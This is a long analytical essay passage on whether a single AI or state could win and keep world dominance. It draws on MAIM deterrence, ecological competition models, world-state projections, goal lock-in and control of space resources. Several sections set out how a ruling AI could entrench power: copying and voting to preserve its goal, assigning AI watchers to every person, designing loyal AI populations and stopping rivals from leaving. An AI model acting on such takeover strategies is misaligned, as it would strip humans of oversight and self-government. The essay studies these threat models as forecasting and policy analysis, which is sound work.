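A state that fears a rival's lead in AI might act before the rival attacks. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the Center for AI Safety's director Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate others through AI. The sabotage could range from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction" and compare it to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

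Rivals would have a strong motive to attack, because a leader that kept control of a superintelligence could dominate them, and one that lost control might endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers already deter each other in this way to some extent. They recommend making this deterrence more stable by communicating clearly what would provoke an attack and by developing ways to check what others are building.

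Sabotage makes the length of takeoff important again. In the attack and defence model, the follower can do nothing until it has completed its own takeoff, but a government can sabotage the leader's AI while it is still developing. If its spies need 100 days to recognise the danger and the sabotage takes another 60, the government can stop a takeoff that lasts 300 days but not one that lasts 30, unless the leader's attack is slow.

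Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under the proposal states would attack before a rival reaches a poorly defined level of AI. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold stresses that a rival's progress would be hard to monitor. A state that overestimated this progress might start an unnecessary war, while one that underestimated it would act too late. Better algorithms are particularly hard to detect, because they don't require a new building.

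A defender of the proposal could answer that deterrence doesn't require certainty. If a leader thinks a secret bid has a 30% chance of provoking an attack on its data centres, it may prefer a slower project that its rivals can inspect. But an attack has to seem likely enough, and it has to do lasting damage. A developer that had copied its model to many places might resume after some months. An attack could also drive a programme into hiding. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor led Iraq to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme.

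Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest when states would carry out such a threat. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's programme in 1963 and 1964 but didn't, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so an open attack on either one's data centres would be far more dangerous than the earlier attacks. Covert sabotage would be less likely to start a war, but a state that keeps its ability to sabotage secret can't easily use it as a threat.

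## What ecology and the history of states suggest

The conquest of Mexico and the American nuclear monopoly were single episodes with only a few rivals. Ecologists and historians have studied competition among far more rivals over much longer periods, and both fields contain an argument that such competition ends with one winner. Under the competitive exclusion principle in ecology, two species can't live indefinitely on exactly the same limited resource. Some anthropologists have applied this principle to states and projected when only one will be left.

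### Competitive exclusion

In the early 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew single-celled *Paramecium* in tubes with a limited supply of food. *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* each did well alone, but when Gause put them together, *P. caudatum* died out. But *P. caudatum* survived alongside *P. bursaria*, which fed in a different part of the tube. The ecologist Garrett Hardin later summarized the principle as "complete competitors cannot coexist".

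The usual model comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Suppose the environment could support 100 members of species A alone or 80 members of species B alone. These numbers are the carrying capacities. If A and B also stand for the two populations, they grow according to

dA/dt = r × A × (1 − (A + p × B)/100)

dB/dt = s × B × (1 − (B + q × A)/80)

Here r and s are the growth rates the two species would have with unlimited room. The competition coefficient p measures how much a member of B holds back species A, compared with another member of A, and q likewise measures how much a member of A holds back species B.

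If p and q are both 0.5, the populations stop changing when A + 0.5 × B = 100 and B + 0.5 × A = 80, which gives 80 of A and 40 of B. If p and q are both 0.9, B can't survive, because when A reaches 100, it uses as much of what B needs as 90 members of B would, and there is only enough for 80.

Two species coexist when each limits its own growth more than its rival's. Suppose each extra member of species A lowers A's growth rate by 1% of its maximum. With q at 0.5, it lowers species B's by 0.6%, so A stops growing before it drives B out. With q at 0.9, it lowers B's by 1.1%, so A can drive B out.

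| Carrying capacities of A and B | p and q | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 80 | 0.5 | 80 of A and 40 of B |
| 100 and 80 | 0.9 | A drives out B |
| 100 and 95 | 0.9 | 76 of A and 26 of B |
| 100 and 80 | 1.5 | One drives out the other, depending on the start |

The growth rates r and s don't affect the first three results. With both coefficients at 0.9 and capacities of 100 and 80, B could multiply ten times as fast as A, lead for a while and still die out. So these equations don't support the claim that the fastest-improving AI must eliminate the rest. Later work by the ecologist David Tilman suggests that when species compete for one scarce resource, the one that can survive on the least of it wins. In a price war between AI companies, the closest equivalent would be the company with the lowest costs.

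Speed can matter in the last row, where each species harms its rival more than itself. If both start with a single member and grow at the same rate, A wins. If B instead multiplies ten times as fast, it fills the environment before A has grown much, and A never recovers. This is the closest match in ecology to the argument that the first self-improving AI will win, but the outcome requires strong mutual harm as well as speed. In Nathan Langley's model of competing AIs, speed alone also doesn't produce a single winner.

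### The paradox of the plankton

Competitive exclusion alone would leave far fewer species than exist. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson described the "paradox of the plankton", in which dozens of species of microscopic algae can live in the same water while competing for light and the same few nutrients.

One explanation is that the algae have different niches, meaning that different things limit their growth. In Tilman's experiments, the alga *Asterionella* could live on less phosphate than *Cyclotella*, while *Cyclotella* could live on less silicate. When both nutrients were scarce in the right proportions, each species ran short of a different one, and the two coexisted.

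Hutchinson himself suggested that conditions change before any species has time to win. But changing conditions aren't always enough, as an example with AI companies shows. Suppose a small supplier is ten times as attractive as its large rival in odd years and a tenth as attractive in even years, and customers who are choosing a supplier divide between the two in proportion to attractiveness times size. If every customer chooses again each year, the small supplier grows about tenfold and then shrinks tenfold, which leaves it where it began. If only 10% choose again each year, it grows by a factor of 1.9 in the good year (0.9 + 0.1 × 10) and shrinks to 0.91 of its size in the bad one (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Over two years it grows by 73%.

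Whichever supplier is small recovers this way, so neither disappears. Ecologists call this the storage effect. In nature, long-lived adults or buried seeds sustain a species as the loyal customers sustain a supplier.

Predators can also keep a strong competitor from taking over. In the 1960s, Robert Paine removed the starfish from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State. Mussels, which the starfish had been eating, crowded out other species, and the number of species fell from 15 to 8. A government might have a similar effect if it restrained whichever AI developer became largest, and so might rivals if they routinely joined forces against the leader.

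### What a niche would be for an AI

An AI would have a niche if its growth depended on something its rivals couldn't use equally well. A Chinese developer may have domestic chips and customers that American companies can't reach. A small model that runs on a phone needs no data centre, and a hospital's model may learn from records that the hospital won't share.

Companies that sell different products can still share a niche. If one company makes AI for lawyers and another makes AI for engineers, but a shortage of the same chips limits both, each still holds the other back. Two companies with nearly identical products could coexist more easily if a shortage of electricity limited one and a shortage of engineering staff limited the other.

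The analogy starts to fail because the model's carrying capacities and competition coefficients are fixed. Species usually evolve slowly, but an AI can copy a rival's ability or be redesigned within months. Suppose AI systems A and B start like the species in the table's first row. If A learns to do B's speciality, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 while p stays at 0.5, B falls from 40 to zero.

Copying can also save the weaker system. In the table's second row, B disappears, but if it learns enough from A to raise its carrying capacity from 80 to 95, both survive. So copying could lead to one AI or to many, depending on who copies what. Since 2023, followers have quickly imitated the leading models, which looks more like the case that leads to many. But a leader that could do every specialist's job cheaply would be closer to the case that leads to one.

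Unlike algae, AIs could merge or agree to divide a market, and their owners could buy or close a competitor.

### From villages to states

The American anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that states also grew by competition. He thought that force, rather than enlightened self-interest, turned independent villages into states. A defeated village in the Amazon could usually move elsewhere, so villages there stayed independent. In the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, desert and mountains left defeated villages nowhere to go, and the winners absorbed them.

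Carneiro extended the idea to the whole world in *Political Expansion As an Expression of the Principle of Competitive Exclusion* (1978) and returned to the subject in 2004. He estimated that the number of independent political units rose from under 200,000 around 9000 BC to about 600,000 around 1000 BC, and then fell. He projected that the number would fall to one around AD 2300.

There are now about 200 states. If their number kept falling at the average annual percentage rate since 1000 BC, it would reach one around AD 4000. Reaching one by 2300 would require a rate more than six times as high.

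States have competed for land for thousands of years without producing a single winner, and the condition for coexistence suggests why. A state that limits its own growth more than its neighbours' growth will stop growing before it absorbs them. In *Size and Duration of Empires*, the political scientist Taagepera (1978) gives a likely cause of this self-limitation. Before about 700 BC, no state controlled more than roughly 1.3 million square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 650 km. Messages travelled at most 100 km a day, so control faded where news took more than a week to arrive. Governors beyond that distance tended to become independent princes.

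The Persians then built an empire of over 5 million square kilometres. They used relay stations to carry messages faster and found ways to give governors power without losing control of them. A ruling AI might face fewer limits than any human government, since it could send messages almost instantly and put copies of itself in charge of distant places. But the telegraph had already removed most of the delay in long-distance messages, and the world still has many states.

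### Dates for a world state

Several researchers have fitted curves to this history. The sociologist Hornell Hart suggested in 1931 that the areas of successive record-breaking land empires follow a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off near a ceiling. Taagepera measured empires in historical atlases and fitted such a curve to the peaks in the combined area of the three largest, with all the world's land outside Antarctica as the ceiling. On that curve, the three largest states would hold only 75% of the land by AD 3000, so it would take even longer for one state to hold all of it.

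Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used a different measure, the "effective number" of states. To calculate it, we square each state's share of the world, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. Four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land have an effective number of 3, because the smallest hardly counts. Going by area, the best-fitting curve was

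N = 1300 × e^(−0.0019 × t)

where t is the year AD. N halves about every 365 years and reaches 1 around the year 3800. Going by population, the curve was 31 × e^(−0.0008 × t), which reaches 1 around 4300. Actual values by area were up to ten times higher or lower than the curve, so Taagepera thought that even a brief world state before about 2600 was highly unlikely.

Taagepera also reports two earlier projections. Marano extrapolated the growth of the largest empire's area until it covered all the land. Naroll gave a world state an even chance of forming by 2200, assuming there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991.

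Archaeological evidence covers a longer period. *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) codes the political integration of 289 archaeological traditions and fits a quadratic curve to 12,000 years of change. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) combines estimates based on area and population, and warns that "projections are not predictions".

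| Projection | Basis | Date of a world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Historical empires | 2200 (even chance) |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by area | 3800 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by population | 4300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration | By 5000 |
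| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Area and population combined | 4600 |

The forecast dates differ by as much as 2,800 years, although all are based on the same human history. The anthropologist Paul Roscoe criticised such forecasts in 2004 because they depend on what counts as a political unit and what counts as unification. Taagepera's estimate of the number of political units before the first states, for instance, could be 100,000 or over a million, depending on how much land a band of hunters controlled. Roscoe also expected different kinds of power to unify the world in different ways, not all at once. Medieval western Europe, for example, had one dominant church and many governments.

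### The rise in the number of states since 1945

The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. That overstates the increase in the number of states, since some existing countries, such as Italy and Japan, joined later. But Taagepera's effective number of states by area also rose, from 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, to 24 in 1995.

*Global State Formation* argues that decolonisation has partly masked a long trend towards fewer and larger states. That may be right, since 70 years is short compared with 5,000. The population figures are harder to reconcile with such a trend. Measured by population, the effective number of states had already fallen to about 5 around AD 100. It returned to that level after 1800, then rose to 15 by 1995. These figures show a strong trend towards a single state if the count begins in 3000 BC, but no lasting trend if it begins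 in AD 100.

Taagepera also gives a reason why even the trend in area might stop. Empires often broke size records by claiming deserts, steppe or tundra where few people lived. States have now claimed nearly all such land, so a state would have to absorb other states' territory to set a new record.

His explanation of the European empires is probably more useful for thinking about AI than any of the dates. Conquest was normally slow enough for the other side to learn the conqueror's technology. Once European technology was advancing quickly, Europeans could conquer faster than their technology spread, and the gap widened as they moved further from home. But their empires depended on the weakness of others, and most broke up as the technology spread. An AI that expanded during a short technological lead could likewise lose control as others caught up.

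### Wendt's argument

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt guesses, without fitting a curve, that a world state will emerge much earlier, within 100 to 200 years, though he says his argument doesn't depend on the timing. By a world state, he means a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence.

His argument begins with the desire of people and groups for others to recognise them as equals with rights. Groups that lack this recognition will struggle for it, sometimes by fighting. Without a government above them, states also keep developing more destructive weapons, which makes fighting more costly. Wendt expects these pressures to move the world through five stages:

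- In a system of states, each treats the others as enemies.
- In a society of states, they accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
- In a world society, they settle disputes without war and recognise the rights of one another's citizens.
- Under collective security, they defend one another against aggressors.
- In a world state, a common authority enforces the peace.

Wendt considers every stage before the last unstable because it leaves some demand for recognition unmet or unprotected. A worldwide empire won by conquest would be unstable for the same reason. The defeated people would eventually try to break away unless the conquerors recognised them as full members. His world state is therefore much closer to Bostrom's democratic world republic than to a ruling AI.

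Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt is a leading constructivist, a scholar who holds that world politics depends on what people and states come to believe and do. Shannon argues that a constructivist can call a world state possible but not inevitable, because very little besides death is beyond human choice.

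Wendt's article leaves some room for choice and allows for many routes and long interruptions, but claims that progress will eventually outweigh any setback. Because the claim has no deadline, no number of wars or new states could count against it. Wendt also compares the process to the growth of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. A nuclear war might interrupt the process in the same way, so even on his own comparison the outcome is inevitable only if nothing stops it first.

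### How far the analogies reach

The long record of states contains fewer independent cases than it seems. Taagepera's curve for area fits well, but a large empire in one century usually means a large empire in the next, so the points on the curve aren't independent. He finds only three sudden jumps in the size of states, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600, which he links to the rise of cities, better ways of delegating power, and modern technology.

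AI could cause a fourth jump in the size of the largest states, but three earlier jumps are too few to predict its size with much confidence. The jump around 600 BC raised the largest state's share of the world's land from about 1% to 4%, and the British Empire at its peak held only about a quarter. A fourth jump might therefore produce larger powers without any one of them dominating the world.

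The time scales don't match either, because a trend that halves the effective number of states every 365 years is almost no evidence about a contest that might last a few months. The competitors are different too. States govern people who want recognition and can rebel, whereas AIs might not want recognition and could copy themselves. If a ruling AI also had to govern people, Wendt's reasons for expecting revolt would still apply to those people.

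Ecology has many more independent cases than the history of states, and its main lesson is conditional. Applying the equations to AI would require estimating whether an extra data centre for the leader holds back its rivals' growth more than the leader's own. The answer would probably differ between chips, electricity and customers, and it could change each time a developer copied a rival or found a new source of supply.

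## Whether one AI's dominance would last

An AI that won control of the world would still have to keep it. Genghis Khan and his heirs conquered much of Asia in about 70 years, but by 1294 their empire had broken into four parts. Human rulers grow old, their heirs quarrel, their officials betray them and foreign armies invade. An AI might escape most of these problems, and some writers think its rule could last for millions of years.

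### Preserving a goal

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most detailed version of this argument in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They use "lock-in" to mean an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. They claim that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They assume dominance, so their argument is not evidence that one AI would gain it, and they say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

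Later readers of laws and scriptures have to guess what the authors would have thought about new cases. An AI institution could instead store whole minds that understood its goal, and run a fresh copy whenever a hard case arose. Errors in the stored data are easy to control. Even if each copy had a 1% chance of an error at a given position between inspections, computers could correct most errors by resetting every copy to match the majority.

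| Number of copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 9 | about 1 in 80 million |

This part of the argument is ordinary engineering. Backups on several continents protect against fires and earthquakes in the same way. But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a war destroys every data centre at once, the institution will last about 1,000 years on average, however many copies it keeps.

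Natural disasters could also strike everywhere at once. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an estimate that such disasters have a 1-in-10,000 chance per century of permanently ending human civilisation. At that rate, an institution would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. They expect an AI to do better than people, because diseases wouldn't affect it and it could run on nuclear power if dust blocked out the Sun.

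An AI also doesn't age, but this may add little to how long it stays in power. An analysis by Anders Sandberg found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, evidently because most fall for other reasons. Ageing may have more effect on a government's ideology, since the economist Bryan Caplan argues that changes of leader were the main cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

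### Learning without changing goals

The argument becomes conjecture when it turns from storing a goal to acting on it. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI a precise goal. Finnveden and his co-authors think a dominant institution would find this problem easier, because it could use slow, expensive methods and ban any AI that might compete with its own. An AI that had taken power for itself would already have a goal, but it would still have to give the same goal to any improved successor.

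Even an AI with the right goal might change as it learned. Error correction protects stored data but can't prevent an AI from drawing an unexpected conclusion from new facts. The institution could regularly reset its AIs to an earlier version, have less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones, and settle important decisions by vote. If 11 copies vote and each has an independent 5% chance of having drifted, the chance that most have drifted is about 1 in 170,000.

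A vote among the copies protects only against random drift, and won't help if one argument persuades every copy to abandon the original goal. To prevent that, the institution could forbid its AIs to consider such arguments, or even stop all technological progress. Finnveden and his co-authors think stopping progress would make stability on Earth quite easy, but a ruler that did so would be in danger from any rival it did not control. They are less certain about preventing drift than about storing goals or suppressing opponents.

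No test could confirm in advance that an institution will last a million years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need an average annual risk of failure below about 1 in 1.4 million. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how lock-in might happen, uses a much weaker standard and counts anything that stays stable for centuries. An even chance of lasting 300 years requires an average annual risk below about 1 in 430.

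### Watching for challengers

Finnveden and his co-authors consider whether the institution could afford to assign a human-level AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. For 8 billion people, that would be $700 trillion a year, more than six times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At the slower rate, the annual cost would fall to about $3 trillion after 30 years, and at the faster rate to about $2 trillion after ten.

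The institution would probably need to do little more than stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Watching other AIs would be harder than watching people, because a weaker AI might not understand what a stronger one was doing. Computer security is another uncertainty, since a single successful hack could do more damage in a world with one centre of power.

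Temporary control could become permanent. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a government likely to stay in power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For control to last for ever, the risk of failure per stage would have to keep falling, even with each stage twice as long as the last. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 35%, and the chance of completing twenty, or about 10 million years, is 12%. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the chance of lasting for ever is about 81%.

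MacAskill also gives a reason to doubt Wendt's expectation that conquered people would eventually revolt. Most of a future population might be AIs, and a ruler could design them to approve of its rule. That wouldn't make the people already alive more loyal, but the AIs might greatly outnumber them.

The same methods could preserve a world with several powers. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their military and police AIs to enforce a treaty between them, as long as each could inspect the other's AIs. Stable goals would therefore tend to preserve whatever arrangement exists when such goals become possible, whether that is one ruling AI or several.

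### Unclaimed resources

Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on outgrowing the world gives a different reason why a lead might last. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A temporary leader could claim the rest, leaving almost none for others by the time their technology caught up.

Suppose two countries have equal amounts of land and energy, but one produces 90% of their combined output because its technology is better. When technology reaches its limits and the other country catches up, each will produce half. But if the leader has meanwhile claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, it will still produce about 90%, because it will have equally good technology and nine times the energy.

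The leader's share didn't rise in this example, because the leader claimed new resources in proportion to its output. Davidson says that a country could become dominant through space resources only if the strongest could take more than its proportional share. To see how much more, let two countries with strengths A and B divide new resources in the ratio A^m to B^m. Suppose the leader starts with 60%, and each round of expansion brings in so much that earlier holdings hardly count. The rounds might cover the space near Earth, the rest of the solar system and the nearest stars.

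| m | Leader's share after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 84% | 96% |

A modest advantage in each round would therefore be enough if the rounds followed one another. Machines that copy themselves could produce an even larger advantage. Suppose two AIs launch identical machines four months apart, and the machines double in number every month until they have claimed all the available resources. The leader gets 16 times as much as the follower, or 94% of the total. If the machines double only once a year, it gets 56%. In the growth models, a leader four months ahead lost its advantage when its rival reached the same ceiling, but here the leader would still hold most of the resources after everything had been claimed.

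Davidson is unsure whether a race for space would work like this. Rivals that foresaw the result might attack first, although the leader might convince them that it would respect their independence. The billionfold gain also depends on having enough raw materials to build the collectors. But the leader wouldn't need all the energy, since even a millionth of the Sun's output is more than a thousand times what the Earth receives.

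In a November 2026 podcast episode from Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Davidson and his former colleague Avi Parrack consider a nearer-term version of the problem. They discuss how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use this to lock its rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. A lead in launches also seems less secure than ownership of the Sun's energy, because another country could build similar rockets.

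The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but governments disagree about who may keep what they mine there. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests restricting grabs for space resources and perhaps delaying large-scale extraction and settlement. A delay would give other countries time to catch up, so the leading country, which would have the power to enforce the delay, would have the least reason to agree to it.

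### Signal delays

An AI that spread into space would find it harder to remain one decision-maker. No signal travels faster than light, so an AI on Earth would have to wait for news from distant places and then for its orders to arrive. The last column shows how long a person would take to do the thinking that an AI 100 times as fast could do during that wait.

| From Earth to | One-way delay | Question and answer | Equivalent human thinking time |
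|---|---|---|---|
| The other side of the Earth, by cable | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | 10 hours to 3 days |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 850 years |

These delays are no reason to expect a ruling AI on Earth to divide. A Mars base would need a local AI for emergencies, but the AI on Earth could still set policy. An order from Earth would reach the nearest star at least eight and a half years after the events that prompted it. Whatever ran a colony there would have to make its own decisions about construction, repairs and defence, so there would be two decision-makers even if they had the same goal. They could still form a singleton in Bostrom's broadest sense, which includes a world whose members all share the same basic values.

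According to Taagepera, states before about 700 BC could control places up to about a week away by messenger, and Rome later held provinces several weeks away. Even with a limit of one week, one AI could govern every planet in the solar system, since light reaches Neptune in about four hours. If events moved 100 times as fast, the equivalent limit would be about 1.7 hours, which is long enough for light to reach Saturn but not Uranus.

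### Drift among distant copies

Finnveden and his co-authors don't think distance would end a lock-in. Every expedition could carry an exact copy of the original goal, and the copies could agree in advance on a procedure for resolving any differences when they met. A cautious AI could also limit itself to settling a few stars close enough for messages to take only a few years.

The main danger is that the copies would learn different things. An AI on Earth might improve its understanding of the goal and send a correction, but a colony 1,000 light-years away would get it 1,000 years later and have to decide whether to trust it. Even a few disloyal colonies could matter a great deal. If each of 1,000 colonies independently has a 99.9% chance of staying loyal, the chance that all of them do is only 37%.

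Competition could then favour the disloyal colonies. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson modelled a race to colonise space and found that selection favours colonists who put their resources into spreading quickly. A colony whose probes travel at 90% of the speed of light reaches a star 1,000 light-years away about 139 years before one whose probes travel at 80%. If the loyal colonies spent part of their resources on anything except expansion, colonies that had dropped the original goal might end up with more of the galaxy. This could happen only if some colonies dropped that goal, and nobody knows how often a well-guarded AI would do so.

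### Defence between the stars

A disloyal colony or a rival AI would be more likely to survive if defending a star system were much easier than attacking it. An attacker would have to cross light-years of space, slow down and fight an opponent that could draw on the energy of an entire star. MacAskill calls it plausible that defenders would have a lasting advantage and explores what would follow, but he doesn't establish that they would have one.

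Physics also gives the attacker some advantages. One kilogram moving at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 28 million tons of TNT, more than half the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If such a projectile were launched from 10 light-years away, the defender would have at most 13 months' warning, or 37 days if it travelled at 99% of the speed of light. Planets would be easy targets, but a defender spread across thousands of asteroids and comets would be much harder to destroy and could hide weapons for a counterattack. Capturing the star system intact would probably be even harder, so the argument that defenders have the advantage is stronger for conquest than for destruction.

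If defence wins, a second AI would be safe once it was established around another star, even if a far stronger AI ruled the Earth. The ruling AI would therefore have to stop every rival from leaving. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to half the speed of light takes about 2% of the energy humanity uses in a year, not counting losses or the energy needed to slow down. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small probes to every star in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies within reach. If that took six hours, a rival with a thousandth of the Sun's output would need about eight months.

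None of this protects a second AI on Earth, where missiles arrive in minutes and a ruler could watch everyone continuously. Lasting rule over Earth depends on stable goals and on avoiding a worldwide catastrophe, whatever happens in other star systems. An AI that wanted to remain the only decision-maker could stay in the solar system and let nothing leave, including its own copies, but it would give up almost all of the galaxy's resources.
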